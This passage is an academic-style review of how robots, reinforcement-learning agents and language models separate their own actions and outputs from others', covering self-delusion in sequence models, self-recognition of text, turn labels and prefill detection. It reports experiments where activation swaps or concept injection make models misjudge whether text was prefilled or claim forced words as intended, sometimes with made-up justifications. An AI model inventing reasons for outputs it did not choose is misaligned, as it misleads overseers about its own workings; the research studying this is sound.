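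In the second case, the model's agency estimate was low even though it was writing and the feedback about its pen movements was correct. This comes closer to reduced ownership than anything in the mirror experiment, but the cause was false visual feedback, as in the many experiments where researchers delay or distort what people see. Kahl and Kopp ran each case once because the program gives the same result every time, and they describe the results as purely qualitative. They also acknowledge that the estimate could look like little more than a tag on an action, because nothing else in the model uses it.

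### An estimate that changes what the agent does next

Kahl, Wiese and colleagues (2021) put the estimate to use in *Towards autonomous artificial agents with an active self*. They considered only the sense of control, the extent to which an action is going as intended. Their simulated agent steers a spaceship that descends at a fixed speed between walls and obstacles, and it can only push the ship left or right. The ship drifts sideways in some places, only some of which have a visible warning.

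The agent has two layers. The lower layer moves the ship and corrects for drift. It updates its estimate of control according to how closely each movement matches the intended one, using the same kind of formula as the handwriting model. The upper layer picks the position to aim for and keeps a slower estimate of control, which it moves 0.1 towards the lower layer's estimate every 50 milliseconds. When the slower estimate falls below a threshold, the upper layer picks a new aim. If the lower estimate suddenly dropped from 0.8 to 0.1, the upper one would take 200 milliseconds to fall below a threshold of 0.5, so a brief jolt doesn't make the agent change its aim. The agent keeps each new aim for at least 300 milliseconds.

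Kahl and colleagues ran 60 simulations, testing ten versions of the agent on six stretches of the game. One version had only the lower layer, and the other nine combined three thresholds with three ways of weighting the layers. The agent's estimate of its control tended to be lower just before a change of strategy than just after it. They take this to show that the estimate helps the agent adapt. But the agent changes strategy when the estimate is unusually low, and an unusually low value would tend to recover somewhat even if the change did nothing.

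Crashes are a better test. A high threshold produced more changes of strategy and a higher sense of control, but no fewer crashes. The agent crashed least when the two layers had equal weight. The estimate therefore affects what the agent does, but raising it doesn't necessarily improve steering, because an agent that often switches aims can keep its movements close to its intentions and still crash.

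This sense of control also differs from authorship. The estimate falls whether an unmarked drift pushes the ship off course or the agent steers badly. A low value signals to the upper layer that the plan is failing, but not why.

### A robot that finds its own body

In *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a program to pick out a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints, in scenes that also contained a person or an identical robot. A separate program cut out the silhouettes of both bodies, and the learning program had no labels showing which silhouette was the robot's own.

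The method relies on timing, because the robot's joint angles at any moment should fit one of the two silhouettes in view but are unlikely to fit either silhouette from a different moment. One network converts the joint angles and the direction the robot is facing into a list of numbers, and another does the same for each silhouette. Training makes the lists from the same moment more similar and those from different moments less similar. To identify the robot, the program chooses the silhouette whose list is closest to the list from the first network.

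With 25,667 real images of the robot and a person, the system was correct on 99.69 per cent of the images that Chen and colleagues had held back from training. With 9,000 simulated images of two identical robots, which it could not tell apart by appearance, it was correct 99.50 per cent of the time. GPT-5.5, given the same scenes and joint angles without special training, was correct in 43 per cent of the scenes with a person and 62 per cent of those with two robots, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

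The robot then used the silhouettes to learn a three-dimensional model of its body, which it used to touch a lamp in 44 of 50 attempts. When Chen and colleagues deliberately mislabelled half of the silhouettes, the overlap between the learned body and the real one fell from 0.90 to 0.11.

This is closer to ownership of a body than to authorship of an action. The program never receives the motor commands, so it should pick out the right body just as easily when someone else bends the robot's arm. An identical robot in the same pose should confuse it. The simulated test avoided this problem by pairing images of the two robots at random.

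Chen and colleagues' work therefore lacks most of what Legaspi and colleagues found missing in 2019, such as background beliefs, causal explanations and the process of choosing. The wider field still builds mainly on prediction. In *Understanding the sense of self through robotics*, Prescott, Vogeley and Wykowska describe an emerging view that layered networks of predictive models can produce key features of a self in robots. *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (2026) more cautiously suggests that separating self-caused from external effects may contribute to agency and the sense of control.

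### Who chose the movement

The human experiments on orders varied who chose the action but kept its effects the same. To reproduce them, a robot would need to register where its goal came from. The ego-noise filter and Chen and colleagues' body-finder have no input for a goal. The other systems have goals, but these come from different sources and play different roles.

| System | Who set the goal | How the goal affects the estimate |
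|---|---|---|
| Lang and colleagues | Nobody: a program drew the arm movements at random | It has no role |
| Lanillos and colleagues | The researchers, as positions for the hand to reach | It moves the arm but is not in the score |
| Kahl and Kopp | The researchers, by marking which digit to write | The estimate depends on a match with the intended digit |
| Kahl and colleagues | The agent's upper layer, from a set of stored options | The estimate depends on a match with the intended movement |

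Kahl and Kopp's model wrote digits only when instructed, yet its agency estimate rose high when feedback was accurate. The spaceship's aims are closer to self-initiated action, because the upper layer selects them from several options. Comparing the two models would not show how following orders affects the sense of agency, because they differ in almost everything else.

None of these systems varies whether goals are commanded or self-selected, though the spaceship could do so fairly easily. Researchers could record the aims that the upper layer picked in one run, then have an outside program issue the same aims at the same moments in another. If the ship moved identically, both estimates of control would be identical too, because these formulas, like the comparator's, have no term for who chose the aim. A difference could appear only if the agent was failing at the ordered aim. An agent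 free to choose could drop that aim, while one under orders would have to continue, so its estimate might stay low for longer. But that reduction would come from failing at the task, and people in the experiments on orders had no trouble pressing the key.

Many learning agents already receive their current goal as an extra input, which Legaspi and colleagues mention as a possible starting point. A program can use this input to detect a conflict when the agent takes an action that belongs to a different goal. At the time of their review, nobody had used this method to study the sense of agency. The method would also need a record of who set the goal.

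## Learning agents that model what they control

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries actions and receives a numerical reward, such as points in a game. It adjusts its policy, meaning the probability of taking each action in each situation, to collect more reward over time.

An agent that learns a video game from the screen image alone is not told which of the moving shapes it controls. Until it learns this, it may waste a lot of practice on things it cannot change. Researchers have developed several ways to separate an agent's own effects from everything else, mostly to speed up learning.

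### Which parts of the screen respond

Contingency awareness is the recognition that some of what happens next depends on one's own action, and psychologists usually study it in infants. *Investigating Contingency Awareness Using Atari 2600 Games* (Bellemare, Veness and Bowling, 2012) defines it precisely for video games. A pixel belongs to the contingent region if at least two of the available actions would give it different colours in the next image. In Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a road, the region includes the chicken but not the cars.

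A car that moves at a steady speed is easy to predict, so a comparator would find a match for it. The car is still outside the contingent region, because the prediction is the same whatever the agent does.

An Atari emulator can return to a saved moment, so Bellemare and colleagues could find the region of the screen that the player's actions affect by trying different actions from the same starting point. They trained a classifier to predict this region from recent images, used it to track the player's character, and gave the character's position to a learning agent as extra information. They tested this on 46 games that they had not used to design the method. With one way of encoding the screen, the extra information significantly improved the score in 17 games and lowered it in 7. With another, it improved the score in 22 games and lowered it in 6.

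In Asterix, the agent's actions also affected the icons for its remaining lives, which Bellemare and colleagues think disrupted the tracking. In games where the background scrolls as the character moves, much of the screen is contingent on the agent's actions. The definition correctly counts these pixels as controlled in both cases, but an agent can control parts of the screen where it isn't located.

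Outside an emulator, an agent can't return to an earlier state and try a different action. Bellemare and colleagues therefore also had a program learn how each action tends to change each pixel, and counted a pixel as contingent if the predictions for two actions differed by more than a threshold. This method was less accurate, partly because no single threshold suited every game. The best threshold was 0.1 for Space Invaders and 10 for Beam Rider.

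### Working back from the effect to the action

An inverse model, the opposite of a forward model, predicts which action came between two successive observations. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) used one to fix a problem with artificial curiosity. A simple way to make an agent explore is to reward it whenever its forward model predicts badly, since that suggests it has found something new. But an agent watching leaves in the wind will never predict them well, so it may keep watching them forever.

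They trained an inverse model and had the forward model predict the inverse model's internal summary of the scene instead of the pixels. Fluttering leaves don't help to identify the agent's last action, so training does not reward including them in the summary. In one test, an agent had to find a vest in a three-dimensional maze while white noise filled 40 per cent of its view. The agent with the inverse model got a perfect score. An agent that predicted pixels did much worse, although it had solved the same maze without the noise.

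*Contingency-Aware Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2018) uses an inverse model to find the player's character without resetting the game. The network divides the screen into a grid, predicts the action separately from each cell, and combines the predictions using weights that add up to 1. Training shifts the weight to the cells that reveal the action, which are usually those around the character. The agent earns a bonus for each location, equal to 1 divided by the square root of the number of visits, so less-visited locations earn more.

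In Montezuma's Revenge, where points are rare, this raised the agent's score from 13 to 6,635. A comparison agent that got extra information from the game's memory scored 6,600. But in Private Eye it scored 24,296, while the agent using only the screen scored 5,316, which suggests that the network did not always locate the character well enough.

Pathak and colleagues wanted their summary to include things that matter to an agent but that it can't control, such as a vehicle that someone else is driving. But an inverse model is unlikely to represent an approaching vehicle unless the vehicle helps to identify the agent's own action. More recent work has addressed this gap. *From Pixels to Factors* (2025) learns a separate variable for each thing that an agent can control independently, and acknowledges that other variables may matter too. *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant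 Features* (2026) treats being controllable and being relevant to reward as separate properties, and focuses on features that affect the reward but that the agent can't change.

An inverse model infers which action was taken but not who chose it. If another player took over the joystick, the model would infer the same actions from the same images. An agent could detect the takeover by comparing the inferred action with the one it had selected, much as a person notices when someone else pushes her finger. Both of these systems record the agent's selected actions, but neither uses the record to check who was in control.

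### How much an agent could change

A robot arm can move a cup only when the cup is within reach. Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius (2021), in *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, measure this kind of control with conditional mutual information, which is how much knowing the action helps to predict what an object will do next in a given situation. For a finite set of actions, the formula is

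*C*(*s*) = *I*(*S*′; *A* | *S* = *s*) = Σₐ *π*(*a*) · *D*[P(*S*′ | *s*, *a*) ‖ P(*S*′ | *s*)]

Here *s* is the current situation, *A* the action, *S*′ the object's next state and *π*(*a*) the probability of action *a*. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. It compares the prediction for one action with the average prediction over all actions.

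Suppose the arm has ten equally likely movements. If the cup is out of reach, every movement gives the same prediction and *C* is zero. If the cup is within reach and only one movement would push it, the average prediction gives the cup a 0.1 chance of moving. The prediction for the push differs from this average by log₂(1/0.1), or 3.32 bits, and the prediction for each other movement differs by log₂(1/0.9), or 0.15 bits. *C* is the average of these differences over all ten movements, 0.47 bits.

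The nine movements that miss the cup also contribute a little to the score, because the cup would have moved if the arm had pushed it. Seitzer and colleagues accept that even an arm moving away from an object counts as a cause of the object staying where it is. Their score therefore describes the situation and cannot be used to tell whether a particular action caused a particular result.

To estimate the score, they trained a neural network to predict the object's next position and compared its predictions for 64 random actions. They tested the score in a simulated task where an arm picks up an object, measuring how well it identified the moments when the arm could influence the object. The score reached 0.97, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, while the simulator's contact sensor reached 0.79. The comparison somewhat favoured the score because the correct answers came from a rule about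 how far the arm could move in one step, and an arm can be close enough to move an object without touching it.

When Seitzer and colleagues gave the agent influence as its only reward, it learned to grasp the object, lift it and hold it in the air. *CAIMAN* (2025) also rewards influence, in robots that move around while handling objects, and *Causal Information Prioritization for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2025) favours actions with a causal link to the reward. These methods are still additions to the usual approach to reinforcement learning. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) notes that researchers have not traditionally described the field's predictive models as causal, and that separating what the agent influences from what moves by itself is awkward without an explicitly causal model.

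Seitzer and colleagues also assume that the agent can observe everything relevant. Otherwise, a hidden factor that affects both the action and the outcome might make the agent appear to have influence it lacks.

### Credit in a team

Agents on a team often receive a single shared reward, which makes it hard for each to learn whether its own action helped. A method called difference rewards compares the team's reward with what it would have been if one agent had taken a default action, such as doing nothing, while the others acted as they did.

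Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, avoid having to choose a default. They train a network called a critic to estimate *Q*, the total future reward expected from any combination of actions. An agent's credit, called its advantage, is the value of what the team did minus the average value over everything that agent might have done:

advantage = *Q*(*u*, others) − Σ *π*(*u*′) · *Q*(*u*′, others)

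Here *u* is the action the agent took, and the sum covers each action *u*′ it could have taken, weighted by its probability under the agent's own policy.

Suppose two robots are moving a table. They earn 10 points if both lift and 4 if only one does, because it has to drag the table. Both lift. If the default is to wait, the first robot's difference reward is 10 − 4 = 6. If that robot lifts 75 per cent of the time, its average reward is 0.75 · 10 + 0.25 · 4 = 8.5, so its advantage for lifting is 10 − 8.5 = 1.5. If it had waited, its advantage would have been 4 − 8.5 = −4.5. Once it has learned to lift 99 per cent of the time, its average reward is 9.94 and its advantage for lifting falls to 0.06, although lifting still adds 6 points.

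These numbers guide learning but don't divide the result between the robots. The other robot also has a difference reward of 6, so the two rewards add up to 12, although the team earned only 10 points. The advantage shrinks as lifting becomes routine because the robot has little left to learn from it. Foerster and colleagues use the critic only during training, so a trained agent has no running estimate of its contribution.

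Averaging over every alternative action is harder when actions vary continuously, as when an agent chooses how hard to push. *A Self-Evolving Default Action for Cooperative Tasks with Continuous Action Space* (2026) returns to a default action for such tasks, but lets it change during training.

### Mistaking one's own actions for evidence

A language model is a sequence model, which predicts the next item in a series. When such a model acts, its actions become part of the series along with its observations. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) showed how this can lead a model to false conclusions, which they call self-delusions.

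Their simplest example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. A model that learns by watching the expert can correctly infer that the prize is in whichever box the expert opens. The model then has to choose a box itself, without knowing where the prize is. It picks one at random, treats its own choice as if the expert had made it, and becomes certain of finding the prize, although the true probability is still one half.

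The mistake comes from a hidden variable, *θ*, the location of the prize. It determined the expert's choice but had no effect on the model's. After an action *a* and an observed result *o*, a model that treats the action as evidence calculates

P(*θ* | *a*, *o*) ∝ P(*θ*) · P(*a* | *θ*) · P(*o* | *θ*, *a*)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The middle term is how likely the expert would be to take that action if *θ* were true. The remedy is to drop this term whenever the model itself chose the action:

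P(*θ* | do(*a*), *o*) ∝ P(*θ*) · P(*o* | *θ*, *a*)

The notation do(*a*) marks the action as an intervention. Because the model set the action itself, the action carries no information about what came before, but the model can still learn from the result.

Ortega and colleagues also use an example with five slot machines to show how the mistake can grow. The best machine pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. The expert plays the best one 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. Suppose the model tries machine 3 and wins nothing. The loss should reduce the model's odds that machine 3 is the best to a third of what they were. But if the model treats its own choice as the expert's, the choice multiplies those odds by six, so overall they double. The table shows the model's confidence that machine 3 is the best after a series of losses on that machine.

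| Losses in a row | Own choice treated as evidence | Own choice treated as an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.01 |

Ortega and colleagues ran three simulations of 20 plays with each rule. When the model treated its choices as evidence, it settled on a wrong machine in two of the three simulations, and in one of those it played the same wrong machine 19 times. With the other rule, it came to favour the best machine in all three.

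They compare the remedy to the brain's efference copy. A network can learn to treat its own actions as interventions if it acts for itself during training while an expert who knows the hidden variable shows what the right action would have been. Training penalises the network for giving the expert's action a low probability, but its memory keeps the action it took itself. The network learns not to treat its own actions as evidence about the hidden variable, because in training they depend only on information it already has. The method needs an expert who can respond to the network's choices, so recordings of an expert are not enough. In 2021, Ortega and colleagues called learning from recordings alone an open problem.

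Ortega and colleagues expected language models to mistake their own outputs for evidence about the world. People write with knowledge they leave out of the text, and a model learns to infer that knowledge from their words. If an assistant guesses that a restaurant serves cheeseburgers, it may then treat its guess as if someone who had read the menu had written it. Ortega and colleagues argue that a model should treat the user's words as observations and its own as interventions. The problem matters less when the conversation already reveals most of the hidden information. To avoid it, a model would have to represent its own text differently from the user's, and whether models can recognise their own text is an empirical question.

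*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) provides more recent, indirect evidence. It interrupted a model's reasoning about its next move in a grid and added a sentence claiming that the model's second choice was correct. In the 201 cases analysed, the model always switched to the suggested move when it had assigned a probability below 0.7 to the move it would otherwise have made. It still switched in 62.5 per cent of cases when that probability was at least 0.95. Tests with control sentences indicated that the content of the claim caused most of the effect.

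The model changed its choice without any new observation of the grid, as a self-deluding model would. But the study does not describe the result that way, and it may be sensible for a model to rely on its reasoning, which can contain the results of real calculations. The model also did not write the added sentence. Putting the same claim in the user's turn would help show whether the claim has more effect when it appears to be the model's own.

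### Tracking where a goal came from

Contingent regions, inverse models, Seitzer and colleagues' influence score and difference rewards with a fixed default all track only causation, so they would be the same if someone else had told the agent what to do. Seitzer and colleagues calculate influence as if the agent chose its actions at random, so their score describes what the agent could do, regardless of what it has decided.

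Their formula would give a different result if it used the agent's own policy. Suppose each of two keys reliably produces a different outcome. A person's influence then equals the entropy of her choice, so an order that makes her 99 per cent likely to press one key lowers her influence from 1 bit to 0.08. Unlike the comparator, this measure would decrease when people follow orders, as the sense of agency did in Caspar and colleagues' experiments. But it would decrease just as much if her own decision made her equally likely to press that key. Foerster and colleagues' advantage has the same limitation, because it shrinks when an action becomes predictable for any reason.

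To tell these cases apart, an agent would have to treat its goal as having causes. *Situation-Dependent Causal Influence-Based Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses conditional mutual information to measure how much one agent's action affects another agent's next state. The same calculation could measure how much an instruction affects an agent's goal. Suppose instructions name each of two goals equally often. If an agent adopts the named goal 95 per cent of the time, the instruction's influence on its goal is 0.71 bits. If the agent pursues the same goal whatever the instruction, the influence is zero, even when the instruction names that goal.

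*Goal Discovery with Causal Capacity for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2025) could provide a way to test whether an agent distinguishes its own goals from assigned ones. Its agents use the states where their actions make the most difference as subgoals. Researchers could assign some of the same subgoals from outside and check whether the agent's internal states differ depending on where a subgoal came from.

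Ortega and colleagues' two-box example suggests that an agent would reason better if it kept track of which goals came from others. If someone who knows where the prize is tells the agent to open box 1, the instruction is evidence that the prize is there, whereas the agent's own choice of box 1 would not be. Ortega and colleagues also point out that choosing a goal when planning is itself an action, so an agent that treats its chosen goal as evidence can also delude itself. To reduce ownership, a record of which goals came from others would also have to lower the credit the agent gives itself for what it caused while following instructions.

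## How language models recognise their own outputs

A language model could tell its own words from the user's in two ways. It could judge from the text alone, as a person might recognise their own old essay by its style. Or it could compare the text with whatever its activations retain from just before it wrote, which would be closer to the comparator. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a collection of tests for language models, calls the first ability "amnesic" because the model can use only the text's statistical regularities and has no memory of writing it.

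Researchers disagree about how well language models recognise their own text. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) recounts that Panickssery and colleagues in 2024 and Ackerman and Panickssery in 2025 reported that models did so more often than chance, but that Bai and colleagues tested ten models in 2025 and found that they rarely did better than chance. A model might also treat its own text differently from other text when nobody asks who wrote it.

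### Less uncertainty about its own text

Entropy, which Legaspi and colleagues proposed as a measure of fluency, also measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. When it is calculated with natural logarithms instead of base 2, its unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. If a model gives one token a probability of 0.997 and another the remaining 0.003, the entropy is 0.02 nats. If it splits the probability equally among six tokens, the entropy is 1.79 nats.

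*From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) reports that Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had a median next-token entropy of 0.02 nats on its own answers in a conversation and 1.74 nats on ordinary web pages. Because web pages differ from chats in much more than authorship, the study also compared answers from five post-trained models, including Llama, each from a different developer. All five answered the same 20 questions, such as how airplanes stay in the sky. The study then gave Llama every set of answers in three formats: as the assistant's turn, as the user's turn and as plain text. Llama's entropy was lowest on its own answers in every format, and the gap between its own answers and the other models' was largest in the assistant's turn.

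Llama's answers might have been easier to predict than the others. G. and Lindsey checked this by having each of the five models read every set of answers, with the answers placed in the assistant's turn. Each model's entropy was lowest on its own answers.

Llama's base model showed almost no difference between authors when given the same texts, so the effect seems to come from post-training. The effect also depends on model size. Models with about 2 billion parameters (adjustable weights) had no lower entropy on their own text than on other models' text, while models with about 70 billion had entropy 0.1 to 0.4 nats lower on their own.

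OLMo-3, a 32-billion-parameter model whose developers released versions from each stage of training, shows when the difference appears. Each version read its own answers and those of the other models:

- The base model showed essentially no difference.
- After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example conversations, entropy was lower on its own text, but only in the assistant's turn. In the other two formats it was higher.
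- After direct preference optimization, in which a model learns to favour the better of two answers, entropy was lower on its own text in all three formats.
- Reinforcement learning with rewards for verifiably correct answers widened the gap further.

G. and Lindsey were surprised that the effect appeared so early, because neither of the first two methods trains a model on text it is currently producing. The robots that learned from motor babbling had to act to find out what their actions did, but a language model can apparently become more certain about its own text without such practice. One possible explanation is that training makes the model more confident in the assistant's turn, so it writes fewer surprising tokens there, and reading this more predictable text makes it more confident still.

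### A signal of surprise

The surprise of a token depends on the probability that the model gave it just before reading it:

*S* = −ln *p*

A token's surprise, like the comparator's *z*, measures how far the actual input departs from the prediction. A token with a probability of 0.5 has a surprise of 0.69 nats, and one with a probability of 0.01 has a surprise of 4.61. If a model picks tokens according to its own probabilities, their surprise will on average equal the entropy. Higher average surprise than this is therefore some evidence that the words came from elsewhere.

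To see how surprise affects uncertainty, G. and Lindsey took a fixed piece of text, added one more token and recorded the entropy before and after (*H* and *H*′). They repeated this with tokens ranging from the likeliest to much less expected ones. The change was roughly

(*H*′ − *H*) / *H* ≈ *a* · (*S* − *H*) / *H* + *β*

Here *a* is how strongly the model responds to surprise. When a token is exactly as surprising as expected, the first term is zero and only *β* remains. The value of *a* was similar in every condition. On web text, *β* was close to zero for both the base and the post-trained model. In the chat format it was strongly negative, so the post-trained model became more certain even after a token that was exactly as surprising as expected. However, the chat measurements came from the start of the reply, where the first word may reduce uncertainty about the following text more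 than a word in the middle of a web page does.

Llama's activations also contain a record of how surprising the latest token was. G. and Lindsey averaged the activations at each level of surprise, then steered the model towards one of these averages while it processed text. Steering towards high surprise raised the entropy of the next prediction, and steering towards low surprise reduced it. The activations also contain a record of the entropy, but changing that record had almost no effect on the actual entropy. In chats, steering it across a range of 0.93 nats moved the actual entropy by only 0.04 nats.

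This signal is the closest equivalent in a language model to the comparator's prediction error, and it affects what the model does next. But a base model's entropy also responds to surprise, so the signal is not specific to recognising one's own text. G. and Lindsey think it explains only part of the difference, and they don't know how the model distinguishes text it generated from other text.

Another of their results suggests that the model represents who wrote a reply in some form. They gave the post-trained Llama conversations in which the assistant's replies were either its own or those of a smaller model, Qwen-2.5-3B. The conversations had the same format, but the activations encoded entropy and surprise along almost perpendicular directions in the two cases. The two models' replies presumably also differed in quality and style, which might have contributed to this result.

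### Familiar text and claimed text

A language model can find a text highly predictable without having written it, as when it has memorised the Declaration of Independence. If models recognised their own outputs by familiarity alone, such a model should classify the Declaration as its own output.

In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct whether it had written various short texts, mostly one-sentence summaries of news articles. The model gave the answer "Me" an average probability of 0.85 to 0.88 for its own summaries. The probability was nearly zero for human summaries and for famous passages that the model had memorised, even though its entropy on those passages was very low. But it was about as confident that it had written a base model's summaries as it was about its own. The model seems to have recognised texts that it could have written, whether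 or not it had.

The study then had the model write summaries as 22 different characters, using instructions such as "You are a pirate". When the model was given no character to play, it claimed the librarian's summaries as its own with a probability of 0.89 and the pirate's with a probability of 0.05. It was less likely to claim a character's text when there was a larger difference in entropy between reading the text as the default assistant and reading it in character (a correlation of −0.81).

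This rule failed when the model judged authorship while playing a distinctive character itself. The best predictor of its judgement was then how much more certain the character was about the text than the default assistant would have been. G. compares this to a Bayesian test between "I wrote it" and "someone else did", with the default assistant always in the role of "someone else". When G. tried 22 other characters in that role, the assistant still ranked among the three best for seven of the eight most distinctive characters as judges. The evidence is correlational and comes from one model, but it suggests that the model mainly recognises the assistant character from post-training as itself.

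According to G. and Lindsey, Ackerman and Panickssery had earlier identified a "self" vector in the activations of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and could make the model claim or deny having written a text by moving its activations one way or the other along that vector. The text's predictability did not explain the model's answers well. Steering the model this way shows that a particular internal state controls the claim, but not how the model works out who wrote the text, and Ackerman and Panickssery ruled out only some of the stylistic cues it might use.

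A model can also represent authorship and still report it wrongly. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked six base models and their post-trained versions whether German chat messages, newspaper passages and textbook summaries came from a human or an AI. Simple classifiers called probes could separate the two kinds of text using the models' activations, but the models' answers could not. The models often rated the AI texts as less AI-like than the human ones, and post-training made their answers less accurate on average.

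The texts came from other models, so this was a test of recognising AI writing in general. Classifiers that looked only at word patterns also separated them well, so the probes needed no special self-knowledge. In a pilot study that came closer to testing self-recognition, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 judged chat messages, including some they had written themselves. Across all versions of the question, GPT-5.4 labelled at most 7 per cent of its own messages as AI, and Claude at most 14 per cent. The task was hard because many of the messages imitated particular students and some had been revised to remove telltale features. Even so, Claude's confidence ratings ranked AI messages above human ones in 69 to 90 per cent of pairs, depending on the question, so the ratings contained information that its yes-or-no answers did not.

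Laubrock also fine-tuned a base model on about 2,000 correctly labelled news texts. Its answers improved on the newspaper passages and textbook summaries but became systematically wrong on the chat messages. A small amount of training can therefore change a model's answers about authorship, and a wrong answer does not mean the information is missing from its activations. Laubrock cites work by Zhou and colleagues that found the same gap between activations and answers when models judged whether they had written a text.

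### The label on a turn

In an ordinary conversation, a model doesn't need to rely on style to recognise its own text, because the markers between turns show which text belongs to the assistant. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how models use this information in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* They placed the same neutral description in the assistant's turn, the user's turn or the system message, which usually holds general instructions. The text in the assistant's turn did not have to be the model's own, so the test concerned only the label.

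In 13 of 25 open models, the activations for text in the assistant's turn were distinct from those for the same text in two other places. When asked who had written the text, seven of these 13 models also answered "you" more often if it was in the assistant's turn. None of the other 12 models did. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, gave "you" a probability of 0.77 for text in its own turn and at most 0.07 for the same text elsewhere.

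Li and colleagues then edited a small part of the activations in six of the seven models. Replacing the values for text in the assistant's turn with those for the same text in the user's turn made the models almost stop attributing it to themselves. The reverse edit made them attribute the user's text to themselves more often, though the size of the effect varied widely. The models could still do arithmetic and report the last number in the text, so the edits had not damaged their general ability to read text.

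The mark also affected behaviour when nobody asked about authorship. In a guessing game, the writer of a message announced that they had chosen a secret number. A model should wait for a guess if it wrote the message and make a guess if the user did. In the models that could play the game, the edits changed which role they took, and any effect was in the expected direction.

Some of this self-recognition may depend on formatting. Qwen's template adds an empty reasoning section to the assistant's turn. When the model answered without reasoning, removing that section lowered the probability of "you" from 0.79 to 0.10. Two other models still attributed most of their turns to themselves when Li and colleagues masked similar additions.

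Ortega and colleagues' remedy could use this kind of mark, but Li and colleagues didn't test whether the mark stops a model from treating its own guesses as evidence. The mark also doesn't protect against a prefill, because a prefill carries the assistant's label too.

### Comparing the answer with a plan

A model could notice a prefill by using what it had planned to say. G. and Lindsey used pairs of prompts to test whether models have such plans. One prompt in each pair left the topic open, as in "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", and the other specified it, as in "Describe haggis and explain why you find it interesting".

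When Llama answered each open prompt 50 times, the post-trained version kept returning to the same few topics, while the base model varied much more. G. and Lindsey take this as evidence that post-training leads a model to settle on a topic before its first word. They then started the answers with a few words, such as "Haggis is", that the model had produced in response to the specific prompt. The post-trained model was more uncertain in the rest of its answer when these words followed the open prompt than when they followed the specific one. The base model was less uncertain after the open prompt, perhaps because the inserted words narrowed a choice it had not yet made.

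In the next experiment, Llama's instructions gave a 50 per cent chance that researchers had written the start of its answer. Llama had to answer the question, examine its answer and state explicitly whether it was "prefilled" or "not prefilled".

As a language model reads, it stores numbers for each token that it can use when processing later tokens. G. and Lindsey replaced the stored numbers for the user's prompt without changing the visible words. In one version, Llama freely answered "Think of a food", and they replaced that prompt's numbers with those from "Describe haggis". They could make the model wrongly conclude that its answer had been prefilled in all eight topic areas, though in some areas only when they made the swap at a particular point.

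In the other version, they started the answer with "Haggis is" and made the same swap. In the five areas where Llama reliably detected the prefill, it gave "prefilled" a probability between 0.56 and 0.99 before the swap. After the swap, the probability fell below 0.01 in four areas and to 0.16 in the fifth.

The swap worked even when G. and Lindsey made it after the answer was complete, just before the model began to examine it. Llama therefore seems to compare its answer with the stored prompt only when it has to give a verdict. To test whether this comparison uses the surprise signal, they split the change produced by the swap into two parts. The part within the directions that record entropy and surprise didn't alter the verdict, while the rest reproduced the swap's whole effect. So the model's uncertainty and its explicit verdict depend on different mechanisms, much as the feeling and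 judgment of agency can differ in people.

G. and Lindsey interpret the stored numbers as an intention, but those numbers also represent the request. The model may only be checking whether the answer suits the request. Someone who saw an answer about pizza under the request "Describe haggis" would also suspect interference, without knowing what the writer had planned. The results before the swap are better evidence for a plan, because haggis does suit the request "Think of a food". Even there, the model could have detected the prefill from its style, since the instructions told it to look for unnatural phrasing.

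On either interpretation, the comparison does not include who chose the topic. A precise instruction would make a mismatch less likely, so a model using this mechanism would probably accept an instructed answer as its own more often. People, by contrast, are less likely to regard an action as their own when they are following orders.

### A forced word

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, had already used a method that keeps the request the same. He worked with Claude models at Anthropic, which develops them. He asked the model to read a sentence and say the first word that came to mind, but forced it to say a random word, such as "bread". He then asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" The model usually said it was an accident.

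In other trials, he used concept injection, adding the activation pattern for "bread" while the model was reading the sentence, before the forced word. Across 50 pairs of sentences and words, Claude Opus 4.1 disowned the forced word less often when he injected the matching concept in layers slightly past the middle of the network. Injecting the concept into the later question, after the forced word, had no such effect.

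After accepting a forced word as intentional, the model sometimes made up a reason why the sentence had brought that word to mind. In one example, the reason was plausible and the model stood by it. In another, the model began to justify "bread", then acknowledged that the connection was strange and stopped defending it. Lindsey still counted such replies as accepting the word, so the results include some rather weak claims of ownership.

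The result resembles Wegner and Wheatley's experiment, in which someone else forced people's movements. In both cases, a matching thought came before the forced action and made it seem intended. The model's explanation came afterwards and did not describe what had happened.

Two controls help narrow down the cause. Lindsey also injected unrelated concepts and measured the effect of the matching concept against whichever control produced fewer denials. Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest effects, and many other models showed smaller ones. The model could still copy out the sentence during an injection, so the concept had not simply overwritten the text.

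But the model might be able to copy a sentence even if the injection had changed what the sentence meant to it. If the injection made the sentence seem to be partly about bread, "bread" would be a natural response, and the model could accept the word without consulting any earlier intention. Lindsey recognises a continuous range between recalling an intention and working out again what one would have said. He suggests that some part of the network checks how well the output fits earlier activations, and such a check could cover either case.

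Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the experiment on the same models. No one seems to have published a replication of the forced-word injection on open models either. G. and Lindsey's experiment on Llama similarly changes what the model stored before its answer, but it shares an author with the original experiment and adds the problem of the altered request.

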